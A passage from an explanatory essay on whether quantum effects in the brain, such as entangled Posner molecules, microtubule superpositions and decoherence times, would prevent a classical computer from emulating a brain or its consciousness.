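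His binding rule uses the combined state of all six nuclei, so this could have solved the problem. But the rule needs a molecule that looks the same after a third of a turn. In earlier simulations by Agarwal, Kattnig and colleagues, Posner molecules kept changing shape and mostly lacked this symmetry. Without it, the three labels have no clear meaning. In *The Biological Qubit* (2022), which builds on those simulations, they calculated the entanglement for 102 possible shapes, and in 95% of them it was gone in less than a second. The longest-lived case showed a brief revival at 119 seconds.

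Based on its estimated mobility, a Posner molecule diffuses about 45 micrometres through water in one second. That is far enough to reach neighbouring synapses, but diffusing a centimetre would take about 14 hours.

Agarwal and colleagues found that a smaller cluster, the calcium phosphate dimer Ca₆(PO₄)₄, is a better candidate. It has four phosphorus nuclei instead of six, so entanglement has fewer ways to spread. In their calculations, the entanglement lasted for hundreds of seconds or more, whatever the dimer's shape. However, nobody appears to have observed this dimer experimentally. Five of the six stable shapes they studied also lack the symmetry behind Fisher's binding rule, so a theory based on dimers would need another way for the spins to affect chemistry.

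All these lifetimes are calculations, and they depend on how strongly the nuclei interact, which nobody has measured in a Posner molecule. Adams, Sinayskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Entanglement and coherence in pure and doped Posner molecules*, note that the interactions measured in ATP are about 100 times stronger than those calculated for Posner molecules. In their model, more entanglement survived when the interactions were stronger, and also when the nuclei on one side interacted much more strongly than the rest. The figure of less than a second is therefore uncertain, though it is the best available estimate. A magnetic resonance measurement would settle the figure if chemists could prepare the molecules in isolation.

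### What the molecules could compute

Yunger Halpern and Crosson (2017), in *Quantum information in the Posner model of quantum cognition*, asked what Posner molecules could do if Fisher were right about all of the chemistry. They found that each molecule could store a qutrit, a quantum unit with three basic states instead of two, in a form that reveals an error in any one of the six spins. In one example, entanglement could raise the probability of two molecules binding from about 34% to 100%. The molecules' natural operations could also prepare a large entangled state that, with suitable measurements, would allow any quantum computation. They left open whether the natural operations would be enough on their own.

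Yunger Halpern and Crosson's result shows only what is possible in principle, since they sometimes assume complete control over individual atoms and molecules, which a cell doesn't have. Kopel (2026), in *The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop*, points out that Fisher says how long the spins can store a quantum state but doesn't specify the interaction that would process it or how often that interaction happens. Without those details, nobody can work out how many steps a computation could take before the entanglement is gone.

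*Can biological quantum networks solve NP-hard problems?* (2019) concludes that Fisher's mechanism might change the rates of reactions in a classical brain network but would hardly amount to quantum computing. The two-neuron example supports this. Fisher's formula for it uses only the probabilities of the labels, so an ordinary program could get the same statistics by drawing random labels for A and B and giving each one's partner the opposite label. An emulation would need to include the link between the two neurons, but it could do that without a quantum computer.

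Larger networks could be harder to simulate. A pair of Posner molecules has only 12 spins, which a classical computer can easily track, but fifty molecules in one entangled group have 300, far too many to track in full. Some entangled groups have a simple enough structure that a classical computer can take shortcuts, but the state that Yunger Halpern and Crosson describe could support computations with no known shortcut. So if Fisher's proposal is right, emulating a brain would require quantum hardware only if brains built and used large states of that kind, which is the least detailed part of the theory.

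### Lithium isotopes in animals

Fisher also suggested a way to test whether nuclear spins affect animal behaviour. Lithium is a standard treatment for bipolar disorder, and calculations suggest that two lithium ions can replace the calcium at the centre of a Posner molecule. Lithium-6 and lithium-7 have almost identical chemistry but different nuclear spins. If the two isotopes affect behaviour differently, nuclear spin could be the reason.

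Fisher cited a 1986 experiment by Jeri Sechzer and colleagues, who gave rats either lithium-6 or lithium-7 over a long period and watched how the mothers behaved. Lithium-6 made them more alert and lithium-7 made them less alert. Fisher called repeating the experiment "paramount". *Isotope-specific lithium bioactivity* (Delacour, Deline and colleagues, 2025) reviews the work since. It describes early studies in which nest building, grooming and care of the young also differed strongly between isotopes. It also describes a later study by Ettenberg and colleagues, in which rats ate measured amounts of lithium in food and received ketamine, which makes them hyperactive. Lithium-6 reduced the hyperactivity more, and for longer, than lithium-7 did.

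These results don't fit together well. Lithium-6 made the mothers more alert but calmed the hyperactive rats. The tests are different enough that both results could be right, but the second doesn't confirm the first. Differences in toxicity or brain uptake could also explain the results without nuclear spin. Lithium-6 is more toxic, with a lethal dose in mice of 13.2 units per kilogram against 15.9 for lithium-7, and sick animals move less. One early study found about 1.5 times as much lithium-6 as lithium-7 in the rat cerebral cortex. Ettenberg's rats had similar levels of both isotopes in their blood, but the levels in their brains may still have differed.

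Laboratory tests have mostly found no difference between lithium isotopes in how they affect lithium's usual targets. The isotopes have the same effect on the two enzymes that researchers most often link to lithium's benefits and on the sodium channels that neurons use to fire.

The exception is in mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy and store calcium as calcium phosphate. Deline, Straub and colleagues (2023), in *Lithium isotopes differentially modify mitochondrial amorphous calcium phosphate cluster size distribution*, added calcium to mitochondria from mice until they could take up no more. In five samples of brain mitochondria, lithium at 125 millimolar increased this capacity, and lithium-7 did so more than lithium-6. At 1 millimolar, roughly the level in the blood of a patient taking lithium, nine samples showed no difference between the isotopes. In liver mitochondria, the isotopes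 still differed at 1 millimolar, but lithium reduced the capacity there. Nobody has yet shown that these effects change how living neurons signal.

### Lithium isotopes in a test tube

The cleanest experiment so far used no animals. In *Evidence for a possible quantum effect* (2025), Straub, Patel and colleagues, including Fisher, mixed calcium and phosphate in water at body temperature with 250 millimolar of one lithium isotope or the other. They shone a laser through each solution for five minutes as particles formed and measured how much light the particles scattered. Each result is the average of five trials.

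The isotopes gave the same result at pH 7.4. At pH 8.1, the solution with lithium-7 scattered significantly more light, although its particles were the same size on average. Straub and colleagues infer that lithium-7 produced more of the largest particles. The difference appeared only within a narrow range of pH. Deline and colleagues had seen a similar difference at half the lithium concentration, but at pH 7.5 and 7.6.

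The result is interesting because it involves the clumping of calcium phosphate, which Fisher says depends on spin. But lithium-7 is also about 17% heavier than lithium-6. Straub and colleagues argue that mass shouldn't matter, since the two isotopes diffuse through water at indistinguishable rates, but Delacour and colleagues cite measurements in which the rates differed. It's also unclear whether lithium ends up where the theory requires it to be. Deline and colleagues confirmed that it enters the particles but could not detect it replacing any calcium, so it may just sit in the gaps between clusters. An independent laboratory should repeat the experiment before anyone relies heavily on it, and the same caution applies to the xenon experiments described in a later section.

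Comparing calcium isotopes could distinguish the effects of nuclear spin from those of mass better than comparing lithium isotopes can. Fisher suggested using calcium-43, the only stable calcium isotope with nuclear spin. If mass caused the effect, calcium-43 should give a result between those for calcium-42 and calcium-44, whereas if spin caused it, the result should differ clearly from both.

A clear spin effect in calcium phosphate would still not be evidence of entanglement between neurons, because a classical model might explain it, as one can for the bird compass. To look for entanglement, Fisher proposed splitting a solution of Posner molecules between two containers, making both acidic, and using a fluorescent dye to see whether bursts of calcium in one match bursts in the other. But molecules carrying matching classical labels could also produce matching bursts. Gassab and colleagues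 therefore ask for correlations that no classical mixture could produce, along with direct detection of calcium phosphate clusters in living tissue and a measurement of how long their spin states last there.

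## The view that quantum states matter for consciousness but not for behaviour

Claim 5 separates behaviour from experience, which people usually expect an upload to have together. If it is right, a classical emulation could talk, work and remember like the original person and yet feel nothing, or have only scattered fragments of experience. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for a being that behaves like a person but has no experience.

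In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) sort fourteen objections to digital consciousness by whether they concern a system's inputs and outputs, its algorithm or its physical makeup. What computers achieve can count against the claim that people have an uncomputable ability, like the one Penrose proposes, because that claim concerns inputs and outputs, but it could not refute a quantum requirement for consciousness, which concerns physical makeup.

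Few scientists hold claim 5 in its pure form. *Neuroscience needs a revolution*, a statement of Hameroff's position from the Oxford research network OMCAN, calls the simplified neurons in standard models, which work only through membrane voltages and synapses, "zombie neurons". It suggests that they may be suitable only for non-conscious functions. But in Orch OR the collapse in microtubules also influences firing, so an emulation made of zombie neurons should eventually behave differently from the person.

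### Wiest's argument from the unity of experience

When someone looks at an apple, neurons in one brain region represent its colour and neurons in another its shape, yet the person has a single experience of something round and red. The binding problem is to explain what joins these representations. In *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, Wiest (2025) argues that an entangled brain could join them but a classical one could not.

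Wiest, a neuroscientist, starts from panprotopsychism, the view that the basic parts of matter have properties that are not conscious themselves but can combine into consciousness. The argument then has five steps.

1. A conscious moment is a whole with many features, and it affects behaviour as a whole.
2. In classical physics, everything that happens follows from small parts acting on their neighbours. "Tornado" is a name for a pattern of moving air, and a physicist could predict the wind without using it.
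3. So a classical brain contains no whole with effects of its own.
4. An entangled state is such a whole. Measurements on distant entangled particles match in ways that no theory of purely local influences can reproduce.
5. So the physical basis of a conscious moment is an entangled state.

Tegmark had earlier denied that there is a binding problem. He argued that a guitar string's vibration is spread along its whole length but becomes a single quantity if a physicist describes the string by its frequencies, and that a thought could be a similar spread-out pattern. Wiest replies that the string can still be described in terms of its small parts, so the wave is a unit only for an observer who chooses to see it that way.

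The third step is doubtful. Wiest needs conscious wholes to do something beyond what their interacting parts do, and the ordinary evidence that consciousness guides behaviour doesn't show that. Consciousness could guide behaviour through those parts, just as a tornado tears off a roof through the pushing of air molecules. Similarly, changing a computer program changes its output, even though the program is only a pattern of switching transistors.

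Entanglement may also explain too little. *Quantum panprotopsychism and a consciousness-centered universe* (2025), which favours the same solution, lists three problems that Chalmers distinguished: how tiny subjects form one subject, how simple qualities form rich ones, and how experience gets its structure. Entanglement mainly addresses the first. In a passage quoted in Qualia Computing's *Binding Quiddities* (2019), Chalmers says that perhaps the biggest worry is a mismatch between the structure of a brain-sized quantum state and the structure of experience. Wiest answers that calcium enters active neurons and alters their microtubules, so the collective quantum state would mirror the pattern of neural activity. On that account, ordinary neural activity supplies the content of experience, and entanglement adds only its unity.

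*Constructing a bridge between functioning of oscillatory neuronal networks and quantum-like cognition* (2025) also treats binding as entanglement, but only in a mathematical sense. It uses classical random signals in networks of oscillating neurons to represent what would be entangled states in quantum theory. A classical emulation could include such networks. Wiest would presumably object that they still reduce to their parts, so the disagreement is about irreducibility, which a perception experiment couldn't measure.

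### The conjecture that forming a superposition creates experience

In *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* (2024), Neven, Zalcman and colleagues, including Koch, propose that an experience arises whenever a superposition forms. Hartmut Neven leads Google Quantum AI. They adapted the idea from Penrose, but leave out gravity and place the conscious moment at the start of the superposition instead of at its collapse.

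They made the second change because of a puzzle about entangled qubits. Suppose three entangled qubits are far apart, someone measures one of them, and collapse creates experience. If only the first qubit measured has the experience, then which qubit that is depends on the observer, because relativity allows observers to disagree about which of several distant measurements came first. If all three have it, the distant experiences could carry a message faster than light. In the published reviews of *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, a reviewer objected that entanglement cannot carry messages. Neven and colleagues replied that this is true in textbook quantum mechanics, but that Penrose's proposal goes beyond it.

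Their own version uses the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in a separate branch of reality. Each branch contains one definite experience. If three qubits go from |000⟩ to an entangled superposition of |100⟩, |010⟩ and |001⟩, they share one experience in each branch. If each qubit enters its own separate superposition, there are three unconnected experiences. If |000⟩ simply flips to |111⟩, there is no experience. In Scientific American's *Experiments Prepare to Test Whether Consciousness Arises from Quantum Weirdness*, Neven and Koch say that a human experience would need hundreds of entangled qubits, if not thousands or more.

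A difficulty is that whether a state counts as a superposition depends on how one describes it. The definite state |0⟩ is also an equal superposition of two other states:

|0⟩ = (|+⟩ + |−⟩)/√2, where |±⟩ = (|0⟩ ± |1⟩)/√2

The reviewer asked which description determines whether there is an experience. Neven and colleagues answered that a system's interactions with its surroundings, or among its own parts, select a preferred set of states. Physicists often give that answer for large objects, but it is less clear how the surroundings could select states for qubits isolated enough to stay in superposition.

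Neven and colleagues conclude that "Turing machines have become intelligent but may never become conscious". This doesn't follow from their conjecture alone. Superpositions form all the time among the electrons in an ordinary computer chip, so under the conjecture the chip should have some kind of experience. A classical emulation would lack a large entangled state matching the one in the brain it copies. Koch accepts part of this. According to the Allen Institute's *Quantum mechanics and the puzzle of human consciousness*, he says the idea implies that simple forms of consciousness are far more widespread than people usually assume.

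### Coupling a brain to a quantum processor

To test the conjecture, Neven and colleagues propose connecting a person's brain to a quantum processor so that entanglement could spread between them. If the brain's quantum state combines up to N alternatives and the processor's up to M, the joint state can combine up to N × M. For example, adding ten qubits to another ten raises the number of alternatives from 1,024 to about a million. Neven and colleagues predict that the person would report a richer experience. Researchers could then compare the person's reported feelings with measurements of the qubits to learn which states go with which feelings.

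Nobody knows which parts of the brain to connect, or whether any are suitable. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* finds no direct evidence yet of superposition in neural tissue. Neven and colleagues therefore plan simpler experiments first, beginning with the anaesthetic gas xenon. In a later experiment, they would attach two well-understood qubits to a biological sample, such as a microtubule or a single neuron, but not to each other. If the qubits became entangled, the sample must have carried the entanglement. Koch calls the human experiment "total science fiction right now" and doesn't expect to see it in his lifetime.

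Even if researchers could run this experiment, it could not confirm the pure form of claim 5. Reporting an experience is behaviour, because neurons have to move the muscles of speech. If quantum states had no effect on behaviour, a person's experience could become much richer and the person would still say nothing had changed. A report of richer experience would count against the pure form of the claim, since it would suggest that the quantum link had affected the neurons that control speech.

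Such a report would also need controls, because psychedelic drugs make people report expanded experience, and a probe that merely disturbed neurons might do the same. Researchers would have to compare the entangled link with one that delivered the same disturbance without entanglement, and keep the subject from knowing which was on. They would also have to collect the reports while the link was active, because standard quantum mechanics implies that once the brain and processor stop interacting, the entanglement left between them does not change what the person is likely to say.

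A clear difference between the two links would be evidence that quantum states can add to human experience. But it wouldn't show that a classical system has no experience, because the subject would be a living person throughout.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) presents the best-known argument against claim 5. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. In the paper's thought experiment, surgeons replace a man's neurons one by one with silicon chips that respond to every input just as the neurons did, until no neurons are left. His behaviour never changes. If the final silicon system feels nothing, his experience must have disappeared at some point during the replacement.

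The man's experience might vanish all at once, but then a single neuron would make the difference between vivid experience and none, and there seems to be no reason why it should be that neuron. Or his experience might fade. Halfway through, he would see dull pink and sincerely insist that he saw bright red. He would reason as well as ever but be wrong about almost everything he felt. The philosopher John Searle suggested that such a man might notice, and listen in horror as his own voice said that all was well. Chalmers replies that nothing in the man's brain could produce that horrified thought, because the remaining neurons would be doing exactly what they would have done anyway.

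In a second version, surgeons install a silicon copy of one circuit, at most a tenth of the brain, alongside the original and add a switch. If the material mattered, flipping the switch could change the man's experience from red to blue and back without his noticing, even if he paid full attention. In 1995 Chalmers thought this version was stronger, but he now prefers the first.

Chalmers extends the argument to something close to software. Tiny agents could take over the work of the neurons, then take on each other's work until a single agent did all of it by keeping written records of each neuron's state.

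The argument applies to claim 5, which grants that classical parts can reproduce behaviour. Chalmers acknowledges that it doesn't apply if neurons do something that silicon cannot copy, so someone who accepts claim 4 can ignore it.

### How a defender could answer

A defender of claim 5 could accept that experience fades unnoticed. Anyone who thinks the all-silicon man is wrong to say he is conscious has little reason to trust the half-silicon man, since the same pattern of signals produces both reports. The philosopher Ned Block also objects that Chalmers calls the half-silicon man's mind healthy only because its parts work as before, when the dispute is over whether that is enough.

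In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) gives an answer that avoids both fading and sudden loss. Suppose an experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, and no part of the pattern is conscious alone. As chips replace more of the brain, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is still brain activity. Similarly, if someone replaced a statue's bronze with gold bit by bit, there would be no exact moment when it stopped being a bronze statue. Halfway through the brain replacement, there would be no fact about whether the man still had his original experience, and he would definitely have no other. So he would never have a faded experience to be wrong about.

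This answer suits a biological theory of consciousness better than a quantum one. An entangled state is a whole, but swapping neurons for classical chips removes parts of it and so changes it. Neven and colleagues hold that the number of entangled parts limits how much a system can experience, so the man's experience should get poorer, as Chalmers says. In Orch OR, if half the participating neurons were gone, a collapse would take about 50 milliseconds instead of 25, so conscious moments would come half as often.

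A quantum theorist could say instead that experience requires an entangled state of some minimum size. Experience would then disappear suddenly, but at a point set by a physical law. This is probably the best reply, though it needs a theory that gives the minimum size and explains why experience depends on it.

### Whether such a state could evolve or be reported

Natural selection cannot favour a state that has no effect on behaviour, though the state might still exist as a by-product, like the red colour of blood. But Wiest argues that if feelings had no effect on behaviour, it would be an enormous coincidence that harmful things like burns hurt and nourishing things like ripe fruit taste good. Chalmers's view avoids this coincidence because it holds that a law of nature ties each feeling to the function of a brain state.

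Neven and colleagues explain the match by suggesting that organisms have some freedom to choose which outcome of a superposition they experience next, and that they choose pleasant ones. This fits badly with the rest of their proposal, in which each outcome has its standard quantum probability. Choices that made pleasant outcomes more common would break that rule, and choices that didn't could be replaced by a random number generator. Neven and colleagues point out that 100 qubits have 2¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes, about 10³⁰, too many for any computer to calculate all the probabilities. A small bias could therefore go unnoticed, but this isn't evidence that one exists.

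Another problem is that pure claim 5 implies people's neurons would produce the same reports of unified experience without any quantum state. These reports are therefore not evidence for the state, and neither is anything philosophers or neuroscientists have written about the unity of experience.

Wiest avoids this by giving the quantum state a function. A standard classical memory network of 100 model neurons can reliably store perhaps 15 or 20 patterns, and Wiest cites a quantum design with exponentially greater capacity. But if human memory depends on such a design, a classical upload might remember less than the original, and Wiest's view becomes a form of claim 3.

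A more defensible version of claim 5 is that quantum states affect behaviour in a way that a classical computer can calculate, as they do in the leading explanation of birds' magnetic compass. Natural selection could then have favoured the states, people could report them, and a classical upload would still behave correctly. But the calculation is easy only if the entangled groups are small or have a simple structure, and Neven and Koch want hundreds of entangled qubits or more. The replacement argument also applies to this version, because surgeons could swap the quantum parts for chips that calculate the same effects.

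### A working emulation and a conscious one

If claim 5 is true, a classical project could still produce what the 2008 roadmap calls an individual brain emulation, with the original's memories and skills. It could also produce one that fills the person's social role so well that friends cannot tell the difference. Sandberg and Bostrom say the criteria for both don't seem to depend on any strong philosophical assumption.

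The project would fail at mind emulation, in which the copy has the same kind of experience as the original. That criterion assumes that different physical materials can produce the same mental state. Under Claim 5, a device with the right quantum states could do this, but an ordinary computer could not. The project would also fail to preserve the person if a person survives only as long as their experience continues.

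Sandberg and Bostrom expect that enough apparent success with emulations would be persuasive evidence that the material doesn't matter. It would not persuade someone who holds claim 5, because that person already expects a classical upload to behave perfectly and say it is conscious.

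## How long quantum states can last in brain tissue

Orch OR needs a superposition of tubulins to last about 25 milliseconds, or about 10⁻⁸ seconds in its fastest version. Nobody has measured how long such a state survives in a neuron, so the theory's supporters and critics both rely on calculations. Their results differ by many powers of ten, mostly because the two sides make different assumptions about what is in superposition and how close the nearest disturbance is.

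### A neuron that is both firing and at rest

The best-known calculation is Max Tegmark's, in *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes*. It starts with a neuron in a superposition of firing and resting. When a neuron fires, sodium ions rush in through its membrane. For a fibre 10 centimetres long and 10 micrometres wide, with a thousandth of its surface uninsulated, Tegmark estimates that about a million ions cross. In the superposition, these ions are therefore both inside and outside the membrane, which is 8 nanometres thick.

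Anything that bounces off one of these ions carries away information about where the ion was. A collision with a water molecule at body temperature reveals the ion's position to within about 0.03 nanometres, the molecule's quantum wavelength. That is much less than the membrane's thickness, so a single collision destroys the superposition. One ion would go about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds before such a collision. With a million ions, the first collision would come a million times sooner, after about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Even without collisions, the electric pull of nearby ions would destroy the superposition in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

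Neural events take 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ seconds, so the superposition is too brief by at least 16 powers of ten. Hagan and colleagues, who defend Orch OR, agree that neurons are unlikely to be in superpositions of firing and resting. They say their theory doesn't use such superpositions, so the dispute is about microtubules instead.

### The microtubule formula

For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink, where the tubulins' electric dipoles switch from pointing one way along the tube to pointing the other. Some physicists had proposed that kinks travel along microtubules and carry signals. A kink behaves like a concentrated charge, which Tegmark estimated at about 940 times the charge of an electron, based on 18 calcium ions attached to each of the tube's 13 columns.

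Suppose a kink is in a superposition of two positions. A nearby ion feels a slightly different force from each, so it gains a different momentum in each alternative. Once that difference is as large as the spread that heat already gives the ion's momentum, the ion's motion reveals where the kink is, and the superposition is lost. The difference in force is about Nq²s/(4πε₀a³) and the thermal spread is about √(mkT). Dividing the second by the first gives the decoherence time:

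τ ≈ 4πε₀·a³·√(mkT)/(N·q²·s)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| τ | Decoherence time | To be calculated |
| ε₀ | Electric constant, which sets the strength of electric forces | 8.85 × 10⁻¹² farads per metre |
| a | Distance from the kink to the nearest ion | 26 nanometres |
| m | Mass of the ion (sodium) | 3.8 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms |
| k | Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy | 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin |
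| T | Temperature | 310 kelvin |
| N | Charge of the kink, in electron charges | About 1,000 |
| q | Size of an electron's charge | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs |
| s | Distance between the kink's two positions | 24 nanometres |

With these numbers,

τ ≈ (2.5 × 10⁻⁵⁶)/(6.2 × 10⁻⁴³) ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds

The published figure is 10⁻¹³ seconds, which is the nearest power of ten. Tegmark's inputs do reproduce his result, at the precision he intended.

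Neural events last at least ten billion times longer than this. A kink would take about 5 × 10⁻⁷ seconds to cross a short microtubule, so its superposition would end long before the kink reached the other end. Tegmark also counted only the nearest ion, although about a thousand others are almost as close.

### The reply by Hagan and colleagues

Hagan and colleagues object that Tegmark tested a theory nobody held. He modelled a travelling kink in a superposition of positions, but in Orch OR the superposition is between states of a tubulin molecule. Hagan's group keeps Tegmark's method but changes its inputs. The table applies their changes one after another, taking 2.5 femtometres, the radius of a carbon nucleus, as the new separation.

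| Change | Resulting decoherence time | Basis for the change |
|---|---|---|
| None (Tegmark's inputs) | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds | |
| Separation of 2.5 femtometres instead of 24 nanometres | 4 × 10⁻⁷ seconds | Orch OR's definition of separated mass |
| Dipole of one tubulin instead of the kink's charge, with the nearest ion at 14 nanometres | 4 × 10⁻⁵ seconds | Calculation from a measured protein structure |
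| Dielectric constant of 10 instead of 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ seconds | Assumption |
| Ordered water and actin gel | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds (published) | Extrapolation |

Hagan and colleagues estimate 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds for the first three changes together. The calculation here gives a slightly longer time, but the difference is small for an estimate of this kind.

The separation makes by far the largest difference, about ten-million-fold. A few femtometres is reasonable for Penrose's gravitational formula, which depends on how far the nuclei move, but the decoherence here comes from electric forces, which depend on how far the charges move. Hagan and colleagues themselves assume that tubulin's mass shifts by a tenth of the radius of one half of the molecule, or roughly 0.2 nanometres, when it changes shape. With that distance, their formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁹ seconds instead of 4 × 10⁻⁴.

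The later version of Orch OR, which involves no change of shape, has a similar problem. In this version, an electron moves about a nanometre, which shifts a nucleus by a few femtometres. For a single charge moving that far, with an ion 14 nanometres away and a dielectric constant of 10, Tegmark's formula gives a decoherence time of about 10⁻⁹ seconds.

The switch from charges to dipoles has the best support. Ions in the surrounding fluid gather around a charged protein and cancel most of its electric field within about a nanometre, so distant ions respond mainly to how charge is distributed within the protein. A computer model based on then-recent imaging of tubulin's atomic structure gave a dipole of 337 debye (a unit of dipole strength) along the tube. But this figure was calculated, not measured directly, and it leaves out the protein's flexible tail, which carries much of the charge and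 was too mobile to image.

The ions that cancel the field are also part of the environment, and Tegmark ignored screening because the nearest ions cause most of the decoherence. The 14 nanometres in the reply is roughly the distance from the centre of the tube to an ion just outside it. That suits a kink that goes all the way around the tube, but a single tubulin is in the wall, where ions can be much closer. In the dipole formula, the decoherence time is proportional to a⁴, where a is the distance to the ion, so halving the distance makes decoherence 16 times faster.

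The dielectric constant describes how much a material weakens electric forces. Hagan and colleagues chose 10 as a cautious value, since water's can be as high as 80. Their choice is plausible, but they did not measure the constant for tubulin in a cell.

### Ordered water and actin gel

Hagan and colleagues propose that ordered water keeps disturbances away from the microtubules, which would let quantum states last 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds. They cite neutron experiments that found several layers of ordered water on surfaces inside cells, and several more that were partly ordered. A water molecule is about 0.3 nanometres across, so these layers extend only a few nanometres, but the proposal requires a protected zone hundreds of nanometres wide.

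Actin, another protein of the cell's skeleton, might fill the gap by forming a gel around bundles of microtubules. The gel's surfaces would be only a few nanometres from the microtubules and would order the water in between. Actin gels exist, but ordered water can still contain moving ions, and Hagan and colleagues cite no measurement of an ion-free zone that wide.

They also suggest that the cell could use energy to protect the quantum state, just as a power supply keeps a laser coherent at room temperature. But the laser's power supply maintains a steady wave of light, whereas a quantum computer must protect arbitrary superpositions, which is a different and harder task.

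Another problem is that the dipole in their formula belongs to one tubulin, but Orch OR needs a superposition of about a billion tubulins for a collapse in 500 milliseconds. That superposition is lost as soon as the surrounding ions reveal which alternative any one tubulin is in. If each tubulin has its own nearest ion and the ions act independently, Tegmark's method implies that the superposition's lifetime is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tubulins. For a billion tubulins, it is about 30,000 times shorter than for one, which reduces a tenth of a second to about three microseconds.

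Hagan and colleagues correctly point out that Tegmark's formula assumes nothing moves appreciably before the superposition is lost. This assumption is reasonable for 10⁻¹³ seconds but not for 10⁻⁵ seconds, because an ion in water diffuses a few hundred nanometres in that time. However, they used the same formula to get their longer times, so this objection applies at least as much to their own results.

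### The temperature objection

In Tegmark's formula, decoherence time is proportional to the square root of temperature, so superpositions should last longer in warmer surroundings. Hagan and colleagues call this manifestly incorrect. Physicists cool quantum devices to make their states last longer, but the formula implies that decoherence becomes instantaneous near absolute zero.

The √T comes from a deliberately cautious assumption about the ion's spread in position. A more spread-out ion destroys the superposition faster, so Tegmark used the smallest spread that quantum mechanics allows given the ion's thermal momentum, about 0.008 nanometres at body temperature. This minimum shrinks as temperature rises, which makes the calculated time longer. Real ions in a warm fluid are probably much more spread out, so the formula is best read as a generous estimate of how long the superposition lasts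 at body temperature, not as a prediction of how heating or cooling would change that time.

Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They show that the formula holds only while the ion's quantum spread is much smaller than its distance from the microtubule. When the spread is much larger, they find that the quantum state lasts for a time proportional to 1/T, so cooling prolongs it. With Tegmark's inputs, though, the switch to this behavior would happen only below about 30 millionths of a kelvin. Water freezes far above that temperature, so neither formula describes an ordinary cold experiment. Body temperature is within the original formula's range.

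Rosa and Faber also criticise both sides. When they put separations and distances like Tegmark's into the dipole formula, they get about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds, which confirms that the longer estimate depends heavily on the femtometre separation. Their own results are less reliable, because their summary table lists 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁶ seconds with no explanation of how these fit with the figure in the text.

They conclude that Orch OR is incompatible with decoherence, because the environment would end a quantum state long before gravity could. But they think Tegmark went too far in rejecting quantum brains altogether. In their alternative, the kind of vibrations Fröhlich proposed isolate a quantum state while it grows, and ordinary decoherence then ends it and produces a conscious moment. They acknowledge that this removes Penrose's uncomputable element. Losing that element would also remove his reason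 for thinking that no computer could emulate a brain. Their proposal still needs a period of isolation, and they have no measurement of one.

### Stapp's theory, which doesn't need long-lived superpositions

The physicist Henry Stapp accepts that decoherence in the brain is extremely fast. In *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), a reply to a paper of the same title, he argues that a quantum theory of mind can make use of decoherence.

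Stapp starts with the calcium ions that trigger the release of neurotransmitter. An ion enters the nerve ending through a channel about a nanometre wide. Because the channel confines its position, quantum mechanics makes its velocity uncertain by about 1/300 of its thermal speed. After the ion travels 50 nanometres to the release site, its position is uncertain by about 0.17 nanometres, roughly the size of the ion. The brain therefore enters a superposition of releasing and not releasing the neurotransmitter. Decoherence quickly turns this into a mixture of nearly classical possibilities, each with its own probability.

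In Stapp's theory, a conscious experience selects among these possibilities, and the mind can hold its attention on one thing by repeatedly posing the same yes-or-no question to the brain. This repetition uses the quantum Zeno effect, in which frequent enough measurements almost stop a quantum system from changing state. Over a very short time t, the chance that an isolated system changes state is proportional to t². If n measurements divide that time into equal parts, the total chance of a change is proportional to n × (t/n)², or t²/n, which shrinks as n grows.

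This part of the theory is doubtful because Stapp's derivation treats the relevant part of the brain as evolving on its own between questions. When a system constantly interacts with its surroundings, its chance of changing over a time t usually becomes proportional to t instead of t². Dividing the time into n parts then makes no difference, because n × (t/n) is still t. The surroundings disturb the brain so quickly that questions posed at the speed of thought would probably come much too late to keep its state from changing.

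Stapp's theory gives no reason to emulate a brain on a quantum computer. He says that decoherence destroys the effects that quantum computers use, and that his theory relies on different effects. A random number generator could imitate the uncertainty in the calcium ions. The mind's choice of when to pose a question is a bigger obstacle, because Stapp says no known law of physics governs it. An emulation could include that choice only if it follows a rule that a computer can calculate, and Stapp leaves it to future research to determine whether it does.

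### Later estimates

Recent estimates of how long quantum states can last in microtubules still differ by a factor of at least ten million. *Physical Principles of Quantum Biology* (2025) estimates 1 to 100 femtoseconds, and the upper end of that range matches Tegmark's figure. Mavromatos, Mershin and Nanopoulos (2025), in *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation*, argue for about 10⁻⁶ seconds.

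The longer figure comes from treating the inside of the microtubule as a cavity that traps electromagnetic waves with little loss. Ordered water in the cavity would interact strongly with the tubulin dipoles and protect their shared state. Mavromatos and colleagues don't adopt Orch OR, and a microsecond would be far too short for the version of it that requires 25 milliseconds. They propose checking whether microtubules split a spectral line in two, as strongly coupled cavities do. If microtubules don't, the model loses its main support.

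Mavromatos and colleagues also suggest that a superposition lasting a few hundred femtoseconds could be enough for microtubules to find efficient routes for energy. They cite algae as a similar case, in which light-absorbing molecules stayed in superposition for about 400 femtoseconds at room temperature. This is a much weaker claim than saying that a quantum computation lasts for milliseconds. A brief superposition also doesn't necessarily improve energy transport, as the reappraisal of photosynthesis showed.

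In January 2026, Dewan (2026), in *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media*, considered surroundings with memory, in which the disturbance at one moment resembles the disturbance just before. Superpositions then decay more slowly at first. If τ_T is Tegmark's time and τ_c is how long the memory lasts, the new decoherence time is

τ ≈ √(τ_T × τ_c)

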